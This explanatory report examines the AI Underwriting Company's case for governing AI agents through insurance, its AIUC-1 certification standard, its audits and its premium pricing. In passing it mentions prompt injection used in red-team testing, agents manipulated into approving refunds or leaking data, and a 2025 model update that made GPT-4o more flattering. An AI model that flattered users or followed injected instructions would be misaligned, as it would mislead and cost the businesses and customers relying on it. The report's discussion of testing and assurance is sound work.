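# The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's case for governing AI safety through insurance

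## The company and its argument

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco start-up that combines insurance, safety standards and audits for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as issuing refunds or writing code, with little human supervision. The company's founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argue that this combination can make AI safer and speed its adoption, and that it can do both sooner than regulation can.

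AIUC's argument starts with firms that feel pressure to use AI agents but do not know which ones to trust or who will answer for the damage when one fails. AIUC described its market this way at launch, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The failures are mostly mundane. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that invents a policy or misquotes tax information. Some failures could do far more damage. In an interview reported in *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), Kvist's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why the seller's own promise may not reassure a buyer, because the damage would be ten million times the price of the product and few software vendors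 could pay it.

### Underwriting, premiums and audits

An insurer collects a payment, called the premium, and in return promises to pay for certain losses. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder must pay to others it has harmed, so a vendor whose AI agent leaked a client's data could claim for the compensation it owed the client. A standard here is a written list of safeguards and tests that an AI agent and its maker should meet, and an audit is an independent check of whether they do.

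An insurer calculates a premium by taking the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and adding its costs, a margin for uncertainty and a profit. Suppose a careful vendor's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a careless vendor's agent has a 5% chance of causing the same loss. Their expected losses are $10,000 and $50,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two vendors apart might charge both the average, $30,000, before costs. The careful vendor might well go without cover rather than pay three times its expected loss. The careless vendor would still buy, and the insurer would collect $30,000 against an expected loss of $50,000.

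Economists call this adverse selection, and avoiding it is a large part of an underwriter's job. Before joining AIUC, Cristian Trout described the usual remedies on the blog of LawAI, a legal research group. Insurers make safety standards a condition of cover, charge less for safer practices, audit or monitor their policyholders and refuse some claims. In the example, an audit that distinguished the two vendors would let the insurer quote $10,000 to one and $50,000 to the other. The careless vendor could then save up to $40,000 a year by fixing its agent. AIUC's case for insurance as a safety measure depends on that incentive, and on the assumption that an audit can tell the safer agent from the riskier one.

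### Founders, launch and money

The founders have worked in AI companies, AI safety organisations and insurance. Kvist, the chief executive, joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work in the global insurance sector. He then became chief operating officer of METR, a research non-profit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Wang, the chief technology officer, founded a consumer underwriting business and held a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who pursue their own projects instead of a degree.

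The investor Emergence dates the company's founding to 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. On July 15, 2025, the three founders published a long essay, "Underwriting Superintelligence", which remains the fullest statement of their argument. Eight days later the company launched publicly with a $15 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment). Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, led the round through his firm NFDG. The other backers included Emergence, Terrain, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB. According to Gallin (2025), who reported the launch for Reinsurance News, the company called it the largest seed round in insurance history.

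Friedman's interest began with GitHub's launch of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Customers worried that the code it suggested might infringe someone's intellectual property. "All his customers were wary of adopting it," Kvist told Goldman. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years, and decided to invest after a 90-minute pitch. Other founders' first reactions to the idea were mixed, according to Konrad (2025), who covered the start-up's launch for Upstarts Media.

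It is unclear how much the company has raised since then. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (February 2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, still gave $15 million. On September 22, 2026, Neely, an adviser on AI governance in Sydney, wrote that AIUC "has raised $40 million", citing an interview with Kvist on the technology podcast Latent Space. The $40 million could be the total, which would mean AIUC has added $25 million to its seed round, or it could be a new round, which would bring the total to $55 million. The February figure suggests that the additional money was raised, or at least made public, after February.

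### The incentive flywheel

The July 2025 essay centers on what the founders call the incentive flywheel, a loop in which insurance, audits and standards each create demand for the others. The loop begins with the insurer, which must pay when an agent fails and therefore wants proof that failure is unlikely before issuing a policy. The vendor's assurances and demonstrations are not enough, because the vendor gains from the sale whether or not the agent is safe.

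An auditor supplies the proof by trying to make the agent invent facts, leak data or take a dangerous action, and recording how often the attempts succeed. The result lets the insurer price the risk, as with the two vendors above. Vendors keep changing their agents and the models underneath them, so auditors return periodically under the plan that Kvist and Dattani set out in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

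The loop requires a standard for auditors to audit against, and AIUC has written its own, AIUC-1. A standard is also useful in lawsuits. When somebody sues over an accident, a court often has to decide whether the defendant took due care, and AI agents are so new that there is little settled practice to compare with. A widely used standard gives vendors, insurers and judges a common description of what a careful firm does.

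A vendor with a certificate and a policy can answer both of the buyer's questions, about whether to trust it and who pays if something goes wrong. It therefore wins customers from vendors that cannot, and those rivals then seek certification too. As the insurer sells more policies, it collects more premiums and more records of what goes wrong, which it can use to revise the standard and the price. Kvist told Goldman that the company would be "tracking, where does it go wrong", and compared the effect on vendors to the lower premium that a driver gets for a car with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

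The sale is probably a stronger incentive than the discount. In the invented example, the discount was worth $40,000 a year, which is small compared with a contract with a large corporate client. This affects which risks the flywheel would reduce, because a vendor that seeks a certificate in order to sell will fix the faults that buyers and insurers look for. It will consider harm to people outside the contract only if somebody can make it pay for that harm.

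The founders cite Microsoft's copyright commitment of September 2023 as their example of the mechanism in AI. Companies were hesitating to adopt AI assistants because they feared lawsuits over copied text or code, the same worry Friedman had encountered at GitHub. Microsoft promised to defend its commercial customers against such suits and pay any judgment or settlement, if they had used the products' built-in safeguards and content filters. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about two months.

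The episode included several parts of the flywheel. A promise to pay removed an obstacle to sales, the promise depended on safeguards, and competition spread it without any new law. But there was no insurer, outside auditor or common standard. Microsoft backed its promise with its own money and set its own conditions. A start-up selling agents cannot do that credibly, so the founders see room for an insurer. The spread of the promise is also better evidence about adoption than about safety, because it did not establish that the products infringed less copyright.

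### Regulation and voluntary commitments

The founders present insurance as an improvement on two other ways of governing AI, one of which is regulation. Kvist told Goldman that top-down rules are "hard to get right", whereas insurance evolves with the technology. The argument is partly about speed, since a legislature may take years to pass a law and years more to amend it, while an insurer can change its conditions whenever a policy comes up for renewal, typically once a year. It is also about knowledge, since a regulator has to judge in advance which safeguards work, and loses no money if it judges badly. In an interview, Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist explained the view behind this argument, which is that AI is developing faster than governments' capacity to deal with it and that market mechanisms can help fill the gap.

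The contrast between private and public governance is less sharp in practice than in the company's argument. AIUC-1 draws on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's standards institute, and on the European Union's AI Act, so some of its requirements for vendors come from the slower public process it is meant to outpace.

The other alternative is to rely on the voluntary safety commitments of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kvist objects that the developers are already backing away from them. A company can revise a public promise when a competitor gets ahead, and nobody outside the company has a contract to enforce. An insurer has its own money at stake, and it can raise the price, decline to renew or refuse a claim if the policyholder drops a safeguard that the policy requires.

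That makes an insured commitment more binding than one made in a press release, but only for companies that buy insurance, which is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it. Customers may well require it of a small company selling a support agent. They have less leverage over the handful of developers whose models everybody uses, and who may, like Microsoft in 2023, be rich enough to cover many losses themselves.

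### Why insurers might judge risk honestly

A private body that grades the safety of other companies' products invites comparison with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. When highly rated securities collapsed, the investors who had bought them bore the losses. An agency whose ratings were wrong risked its reputation but did not have to cover those losses.

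The founders argue that an insurer is in a different position because it loses money if it misjudges risk in either direction. If it rates a dangerous agent as safe, it charges too little to cover the claims. If it rates a safe agent as dangerous, it charges too much and loses the customer to a rival. Trout, Dattani and Kvist add in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers want companies to adopt AI because adoption opens a new market for them. On this account, an insurer has no reason to exaggerate the danger, as a cautious official might, or to hide it, as a vendor might.

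The argument holds for whoever pays the claims. AIUC works with established insurers, which back its policies, and The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) describes these partners as some of the largest insurance companies. The incentive to be truthful therefore falls mainly on them. AIUC, which writes the standard, has the same incentive to the extent that it shares in the losses or would lose its partners after a run of bad risks. TBPN Digest describes the standard as modelled partly on the ratings of Moody's, an awkward precedent because Moody's was one of the agencies whose grades failed in 2008. The founders would reply that a rating backed by insurance differs from a rating alone.

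An insurer's incentive to price risk accurately also depends on how soon its errors show up. In car insurance they show up within months, because drivers have accidents often. An insurer that underestimates the risk of a rare and very large AI accident may collect premiums for years and look prudent. The incentive is therefore strongest for the small, frequent failures of AI agents and weakest for the disasters suggested by "superintelligence" in the essay's title.

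### The 25 proposals and the part left to government

In the essay, the founders propose 25 actions, which they sort by layer of the AI industry: agents, foundation models and data centres. Agents are the products that businesses buy, and their failures mostly hurt the buyer or the buyer's customers. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which developers build agents. A flaw in one of these models can affect thousands of products at once, which is a problem for insurers because insurance works best when losses do not all happen together. Data centres hold the computers that train and run the models, and create risks to property and security as well as to software users.

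Several of the proposals involve government action, and some include mandates, which are laws that require certain companies to carry insurance. The economic case for a mandate is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer that has $50 million in assets but might cause $1 billion of harm has little reason to buy insurance for the other $950 million, which its victims would otherwise bear. A mandate makes the developer pay to cover that harm and gives an insurer the right to inspect the developer.

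Other proposals concern a government backstop, a state promise to pay losses above the amount that private insurers cover. An insurer facing a loss that could bankrupt it may refuse to offer any policy, but a backstop lets it price the part of the risk it can carry. However, because the insurer no longer pays for the very worst outcomes, it has less reason to judge them accurately.

The founders also want clearer liability, which the flywheel depends on. A vendor buys liability insurance because it expects to have to pay for the harm it causes. If nobody knows whether the vendor, the model's developer or the customer will have to pay, an underwriter cannot estimate the loss, and each of the three can hope that another will pay. Only legislatures and courts can settle who is liable. The proposed market would therefore work within public law, and the claim that it is faster than regulation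 applies best to the parts that need no new law, such as certifying an agent for a corporate buyer.

The founders have gone further in their later writing. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that current liability law will not suffice for frontier AI, the most capable models. They write that courts are slow and poorly equipped for the subject, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. They propose that the frontier companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Since members would pay for one another's accidents, each would have a financial reason to object when another neglected safety.

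## The AIUC-1 standard and how an agent is certified

AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. Lovable (2026), whose agent builds software from users' descriptions, counted 51 requirements when it earned its certificate in July 2026. Vendors supply evidence that includes written policies, safeguards built into the product, working procedures and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

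### What the standard requires

The requirements fall into six areas, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by Schellman, one of the standard's auditors. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* and msaleme, the developer of an open-source testing tool, list individual requirements. Suppose a software company sells retailers an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. One requirement from each area might apply to the agent as follows.

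| Area | Requirement | What it could mean for the refund agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Establish and communicate a policy on input data | The vendor tells shops whether it keeps customers' messages | CompliancePoint |
| Security | Detect adversarial input | The system notices a message with hidden instructions to approve every refund | msaleme |
| Safety | Have a third party test for harmful outputs | An outsider tries to make the agent give dangerous advice | msaleme |
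| Reliability | Restrict unsafe tool calls (actions in other programs) | The agent cannot pay out more than a set amount | msaleme |
| Accountability | Have a plan for AI failures | A named person can take the agent offline | Schellman |
| Society | Put up guardrails against cyber exploitation | The agent refuses to write malicious software | Schellman |

A data policy and a failure plan are documents the company writes, but a refund limit is part of the software, so a tester can check it by trying to get around it. ISO 42001 is the international standard for how a company manages AI. It does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1.

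Some of the requirements are mandatory and others are optional. All seven in data and privacy are mandatory, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Besides the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act, AIUC drew on documents that Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, lists as ISO 42001, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and the OWASP Top 10 (a list of common security weaknesses).

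### Revisions in 2026

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and introduced controls for agents that speak, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls for that version. Lovable's July figure of 51 suggests that AIUC had added two by then, unless the companies counted differently.

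The additions may relate to coding agents. Lovable's summary of the requirements includes secure defaults for generated code, management of secrets (the passwords and keys that give one program access to another), and sandboxing, which means running code in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do. These requirements would matter little for an agent that only answers questions about deliveries.

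The standard is updated quarterly, far faster than legislation, which gives some support to the founders' argument about speed. However, certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version of the standard was used.

### How the refund agent gets its certificate

The vendor first decides which product to certify. Schellman suggests that a company with several agents start with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone or handle the most sensitive data. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". This gives the vendor a good deal of discretion over what the certificate covers. For example, it could certify a version that only looks up orders and then sell shops one that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers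 to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included.

AIUC's own staff then compare the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the requirements and help the vendor add anything that is missing. For example, they might find that the vendor has no procedure for responding if the agent pays out hundreds of mistaken refunds overnight, and work with the vendor to develop one.

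Once the vendor has closed these gaps, AIUC red-teams the agent. The testers use methods such as prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. The amount of testing seems to vary. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 tests of an agent it had developed, while Fieldguide described thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.

An agent that fails 1 in 300 tests on average has about a 5% chance, (1 − 1/300)^900, of passing 900 independent tests without a failure. If an agent passes all 900, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such tests is below 1 in 300. That is useful to an insurer worried about mistaken refunds, but an agent that faced 100,000 equally difficult messages a year could still fail more than 300 times. Real customers are mostly easier to deal with than testers, though a determined fraudster may be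 harder, so the failure rate in use could be higher or lower than in testing.

An outside auditor carries out the last check, which according to Sensiba is a review of the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British firm's part of the work, the Operational Controls Audit, as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and controls. The auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman estimates that most organisations need four to eight weeks for the whole process.

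After that, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the vendor goes through a full audit once a year. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends that buyers also ask for the latest quarterly results.

It is less clear what happens when an agent fails a test. Before certification, the vendor can presumably repair the fault and try again. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, told users that Lovable is re-tested every quarter "to keep" its certificate, which implies that a vendor can lose it after a bad result. Schellman's account of the process gives no pass mark, no deadline for repairs and no rule about telling buyers, so an outsider cannot judge how strict the quarterly tests are.

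### The comparison with SOC 2

Corporate buyers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses the vendor's controls over its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs these reports. Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, has called AIUC-1 "a SOC 2 for AI agents", a phrase msaleme quotes to promote the testing tool. Venables may have a financial stake in AIUC, since Fortune (2025) listed a former Google Cloud security chief among its investors.

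The phrase fairly describes how vendors use the certificate. They can give every buyer the same independent evidence instead of answering each security team's questions from scratch. But a SOC 2 report covers a company's general controls, such as who may log in to its servers, and leaves out risks specific to agents. A vendor with a clean SOC 2 report could still have a refund agent that obeys any customer who claims to be the manager. An AIUC-1 certificate does not replace a SOC 2 report, and Fieldguide holds both.

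SOC 2 also has a professional body behind it, the accountants' AICPA, whereas AIUC-1 depends on the authority of the start-up that wrote it. SOC 2 has still had quality problems. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" report have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC-1's auditors will face the same pressure.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments for AI agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the partners' claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems. The product is still in pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

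The partnership could bring AIUC-1 to the many accountants who already perform SOC 2 work, and it would lend the standard some of the AICPA's reputation. It would settle the question of authority only if the AICPA gained a say in the requirements or in who may audit against them.

### Certified companies

Lovable announced its certificate on July 22, 2026, as the first platform for coding agents to earn one. Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, covered the certificate and its attached insurance in August and reported that 80% of Lovable's builders are non-technical. Such users are unlikely to spot a security flaw in the code the agent writes, so they have more to gain from an outside check than a professional programmer would. The check covers Lovable's agent but not every app built with it, and a user can still ask for an app that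 handles data badly.

Fieldguide earned its certificate in May. KPMG followed on August 27 with aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed itself, and told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The accounting-software company BlackLine announced its certificate on November 18, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. KPMG's joint press release with AIUC also lists the customer-service agent Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor as certified.

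Lovable claimed to be the first certified coding platform, Fieldguide the first platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG the first Big Four accounting firm, and BlackLine the first platform for financial operations. Vendors therefore seem to value the certificate partly because their direct competitors do not yet have one. The founders expect the flywheel to begin this way, but once certificates are common, a vendor will gain little by having one and may prefer the cheapest and quickest way to get it.

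### Who controls the standard and who pays

AIUC writes AIUC-1 and decides when to change it. Stanford, MIT, the research non-profit MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, have given input. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders, mostly from very large companies, also helps shape the standard. Their employers buy AI agents, which gives them a reason to want strict requirements, but some of these companies also make agents. KPMG, for example, announced in one press release that its agent had passed and that it would join the consortium. Security chiefs will also tend to think first of their own companies, and less of a shopper whose details leak or a stranger whom a fraudster targets through the agent.

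AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman became the first accredited auditor on February 3 (Schellman, 2026). Coalfire announced provisional accreditation in May (Coalfire, 2026), and Sensiba has named BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other members of the group. A provisionally accredited firm gains full status after a witness audit, in which an observer follows its work on a real client. Sensiba completed its witness audit in the autumn and announced its full accreditation on November 4 (Sensiba, 2026).

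ISO 42001 auditors answer to accreditation bodies that did not write the standard. The American body ANAB, for instance, accredits Sensiba for ISO 42001 audits. No accreditation body separate from AIUC oversees the firms that audit against AIUC-1.

The vendor chooses its auditor, as in the arrangement that the founders criticise in bond ratings. Schellman says that it avoids conflicts of interest because it assesses companies but never advises them. AIUC does advise them, however, so the problem remains. Its staff help a vendor prepare, test the agent, issue the certificate and sell the insurance that the certificate makes possible. At each stage AIUC has a commercial reason to want the vendor to succeed. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

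The founders answer that an insurer loses money on a dangerous agent, but this gives AIUC a reason to be strict only to the extent that AIUC pays the claims itself. Suppose AIUC certifies the careless vendor from the earlier example, so that the insurer charges $10,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $50,000. AIUC would have a strong reason to refuse the certificate if it bore the whole $40,000 shortfall. But if established insurers bore nine-tenths of it, AIUC's expected cost would be $4,000, and a certification fee of $20,000 (another invented figure) would more than make up for it.

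The threat of losing those insurers may discipline AIUC more than its direct share of any loss does, but it works slowly and only through losses that the policies cover. If a certified vendor buys no insurance, no insurer's money is at risk. The outside auditor collects its fee whether or not the agent later causes harm, and mainly risks its reputation and accreditation.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* addresses the same problem among developers of the most capable models. It opposes letting developers choose their own safety auditors and argues for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. AIUC-1 combines the two approaches, since the vendor picks the auditor and an insurer may have money at stake. By the article's reasoning, the certificate's credibility comes from the insurance, so a certificate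 without it deserves less trust.

### Reactions from practitioners

Much of the praise for AIUC-1 comes from companies that earn money from it or hold its certificate. Sensiba, which sells audits against the standard, calls it the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents. Chris Szymansky, Fieldguide's co-founder and technology chief, praised what it certifies when Fieldguide announced its own certificate. These companies know the process firsthand but have little reason to discuss its faults.

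Resilient Cyber approves of AIUC-1 because of its design. The newsletter had already argued that companies should govern agents by extending their existing security frameworks instead of replacing them, and it finds that AIUC-1 does this. Each requirement refers to an established framework, and the new material covers what those frameworks leave out. This should make AIUC-1 easier to adopt for security teams that already work with NIST or ISO documents.

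More detached reviewers are cautious about the standard's status. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software-quality standards, calls it an "attempt" at a standard and warns that a single small company is behind it. The catalogue includes it because the topic is important. Zeltser considers a certificate useful evidence that somebody has tested an agent's controls, and thinks its eventual value will depend on several more cycles of audits and scrutiny. He considers buyer demand the clearest reason for a vendor to get one.

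### The society requirements and severe risks

The society area covers the most serious harms in the standard, which Schellman summarises as cyber exploitation, misuse of the system and threats to national security. A test of one product is least informative about these harms, partly because of how the standard treats them. Zeltser notes that the safety and society areas involve judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy some of their controls with documentation alone. A company might therefore pass by writing a policy against misuse, without showing that the agent follows it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing was done for these two areas.

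Where AIUC does test, the value of the result depends on the product. A criminal who wants malicious software is unlikely to ask a shop's refund agent for it, so a refusal by that agent prevents little harm. They might well try a coding agent, and strong safeguards there would remove a real opportunity, but they could still switch to a rival product or to a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

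The number of tests also limits what certification can show. If an agent passes 900 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 300. But for a failure that could cause a disaster, even a rate of one in a million may be too high. Ruling out a higher rate than that with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tester would have to know in advance what kind of attack to simulate.

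Some severe risks also lie outside the product. A foundation model's dangerous abilities come from its training, which the vendor of a refund agent neither controls nor sees. Certifying the products built on a model offers no protection if someone steals the model from its developer, or if it causes harm while the developer is still testing it. Only examining the developer could address those dangers, but AIUC-1 assesses particular agents in use.

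## What the insurance covers and how it is priced

An AIUC policy involves four parties. The vendor sells an AI agent and buys the insurance. The customer uses the agent and may be harmed if it fails. AIUC tests the agent and arranges the policy, and an established insurer pays the claims. When AIUC launched, Fortune reported that the policies would cover both vendors and customers when an agent causes harm.

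### Who carries the loss

Traditional insurers hold the risk on their own balance sheets, according to TBPN Digest. The consultant Joerg Proeve names one of them, Beazley, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Proeve describes AIUC as a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which means that Beazley has authorised AIUC to issue policies on its behalf. Beazley's name is on the policies, so Beazley must pay if a claim succeeds. The announcements of AIUC's best-known policy do not name Beazley, but Lovable's insurance also came from Lloyd's, which fits Proeve's account.

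AIUC therefore seems to bear little or none of the loss. Coverholders usually earn a commission on each policy, and some also receive a share of the profit when claims are low. AIUC's terms with its insurers are not public, but unless it has a profit share or some other stake, the money at risk is Beazley's. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, though those losses could come from testing costs rather than claims.

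### The ElevenLabs policy

The best-known policy belongs to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. ElevenLabs (2026) announced it on February 11 in a press release that AIUC issued. The insurance covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for work such as customer support and scheduling. The release gives one example of a loss, an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. TBPN Digest gives leaked data and unauthorised advice as further examples. It also reports that companies buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most.

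According to ElevenLabs, the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before the policy began, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed all of 417 tests for data leaks, its failure rate on such tests would be below about 1 in 140, with 95% confidence. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, on ElevenLabs' website, explains that AIUC-1 testing produces pass and fail rates for each category. ElevenLabs has announced the number of tests but not those rates.

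ElevenLabs says its platform has more than three million voice agents, which its customers give different instructions and different access to data. ElevenLabs estimates that an agent built there starts up to 75% of the way to its own AIUC-1 certificate. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, finished the remaining work in four weeks. The announcements do not make clear whether a customer needs its own certificate before the insurance applies to its agent.

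They also leave out the insurer, the price, the exclusions and the limit (the most the policy will pay). AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per policyholder, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. ElevenLabs may have bought less than that.

According to TBPN Digest, AIUC called ElevenLabs' policy the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. Other insurers already covered AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, which pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, since 2018. PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses* dates a Lloyd's product for AI malfunctions to May 2025. Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* reported that Armilla, a specialist agency, and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer had also developed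 a policy. It covers legal claims and losses from hallucinations (false output) and from models whose performance declines. An agent could cause either kind of loss. ElevenLabs made the narrower, more defensible claim that it was the first company with a policy for voice agents backed by AIUC-1.

### What a safeguard saves

A premium based on expected loss could encourage safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vendor's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, which makes the expected loss $100,000 a year. If the insurer wants claims to take 60% of premiums, leaving the rest for costs and profit, it charges $100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $167,000.

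The vendor could halve the chance of a loss with a safeguard that costs $30,000 a year. The expected loss would fall to $50,000. If the premium fully reflected the change, it would fall to about $83,000, saving the vendor about $83,000. But if the insurer offered only a 10% discount for the safeguard, the vendor would save about $17,000 and be about $13,000 worse off for installing it, even though it would still prevent $50,000 of expected losses.

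The safeguard pays for itself only if the discount is at least 18%. That is realistic, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. AIUC staff led the paper, and its 37 authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. No public figures show what discount AIUC's policyholders receive. The strength of the incentive depends on how well the insurer can tell that an agent has become safer and how much of the expected saving it passes on to the policyholder.

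### Pricing without years of claims

Insurers usually learn the probability of a loss from past claims, but there are few claims for AI agents, and old ones soon lose their value. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose to use tests as a substitute, with this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

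Severity is the cost of a failure. An insurer can estimate it from similar human errors, such as a data breach by an employee, and use red-teaming to see how bad a failure could get. It estimates the probability of failure by testing the agent under normal working conditions. Exposure is how much the agent is used. The remaining factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that many policyholders suffer losses together.

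Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refund agent handles 200,000 conversations a year and makes a costly mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tests. If it errs as often in real conversations and each mistake loses $2,000, the expected annual loss is 20 × $2,000, or $40,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.25 for the danger of simultaneous losses, which brings it to $60,000. If the insurer keeps 40% of the premium for costs and profit, it charges $100,000.

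This method can distinguish between two agents that use the same model but have different safeguards, which an industry average cannot. It can also reflect a recent software update. But the price is only as accurate as the failure rate measured in testing. If real customers trigger the mistake three times as often as the testers did, the premium should have been $300,000.

Proeve doubts that anyone has established the connection between test scores and insurance claims. A hallucination rate changes with the test, the tester, the model version and the business that uses the agent. An underwriter would need evidence that a worse score predicts more claims, and evidence of how much those claims cost and how they add up across all the policies. Proeve had not seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. Proeve also objects, in Insurance Thought Leadership, that the data are not independent when AIUC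 or Armilla both evaluates an agent and sells the insurance.

Trout and colleagues partly answer the objection with the example of nuclear insurance. By the 1970s, insurers priced accidents accurately with very little data, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. Inspection can evidently make up for some missing claims data. But an AI vendor can replace an agent's underlying model overnight, whereas a reactor changes slowly. The objection should weaken if AIUC publishes its insurance claims alongside the test scores that preceded them.

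### One model, many losses

To see how a shared model affects an insurer's finances, suppose the insurer sells the $167,000 policy from the earlier example to 1,000 vendors. It collects about $167 million a year and expects to pay $100 million. If the vendors' failures are unrelated, about 20 of them will have a $5 million loss each in a typical year. The insurer would run out of premiums at the 34th loss, and that would happen in well under 1% of years.

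Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model with a 2% chance of appearing each year. The expected annual loss is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $5 billion in about one year in fifty. It would have to hold far more capital to survive such a year, and policyholders would pay for that capital through higher premiums.

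The real market is somewhere between these cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of it, according to Trout and colleagues. A change to one model can reach all its users within days, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and withdrew the update a week later. But each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses, and most developers keep a rival's model as a backup. Nobody has yet recorded a catastrophic loss of this kind.

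Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. That advice is hard to reconcile with AIUC's marketing, which uses hallucinations as a leading example of what the insurance is for. If an agent invents a refund policy, the fault may lie in the model or in the vendor's instructions, and such an exclusion would apply only if it lay in the model. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell without detailed logs. An investigator might have to run the same request through the underlying model on its own to see whether it makes the same mistake.

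CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A vendor whose insurance policy excluded model failures might therefore recover little from either its insurer or its model supplier. Whether ElevenLabs' policy has this exclusion is not public.

### Silent cover and the spread of exclusions

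Most insurance for AI losses in 2026 is unintentional. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover, which comes from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. The insurers never charged for the risk, and policyholders may find that they are not covered. For example, some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

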